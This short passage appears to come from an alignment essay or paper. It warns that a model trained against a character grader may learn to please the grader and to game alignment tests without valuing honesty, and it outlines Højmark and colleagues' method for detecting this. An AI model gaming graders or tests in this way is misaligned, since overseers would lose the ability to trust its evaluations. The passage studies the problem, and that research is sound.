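However, a grader decides which answers show good character, and a model could learn to please that grader in many situations without caring about honesty or anyone's welfare. Higher scores on alignment tests can't rule this out, because a model that has learned to please graders will try to do well on those tests too. Researchers could check using Højmark and colleagues' method. They would teach one copy of the model that graders now prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance, teach another copy that graders prefer the admission, and see whether both stayed honest.
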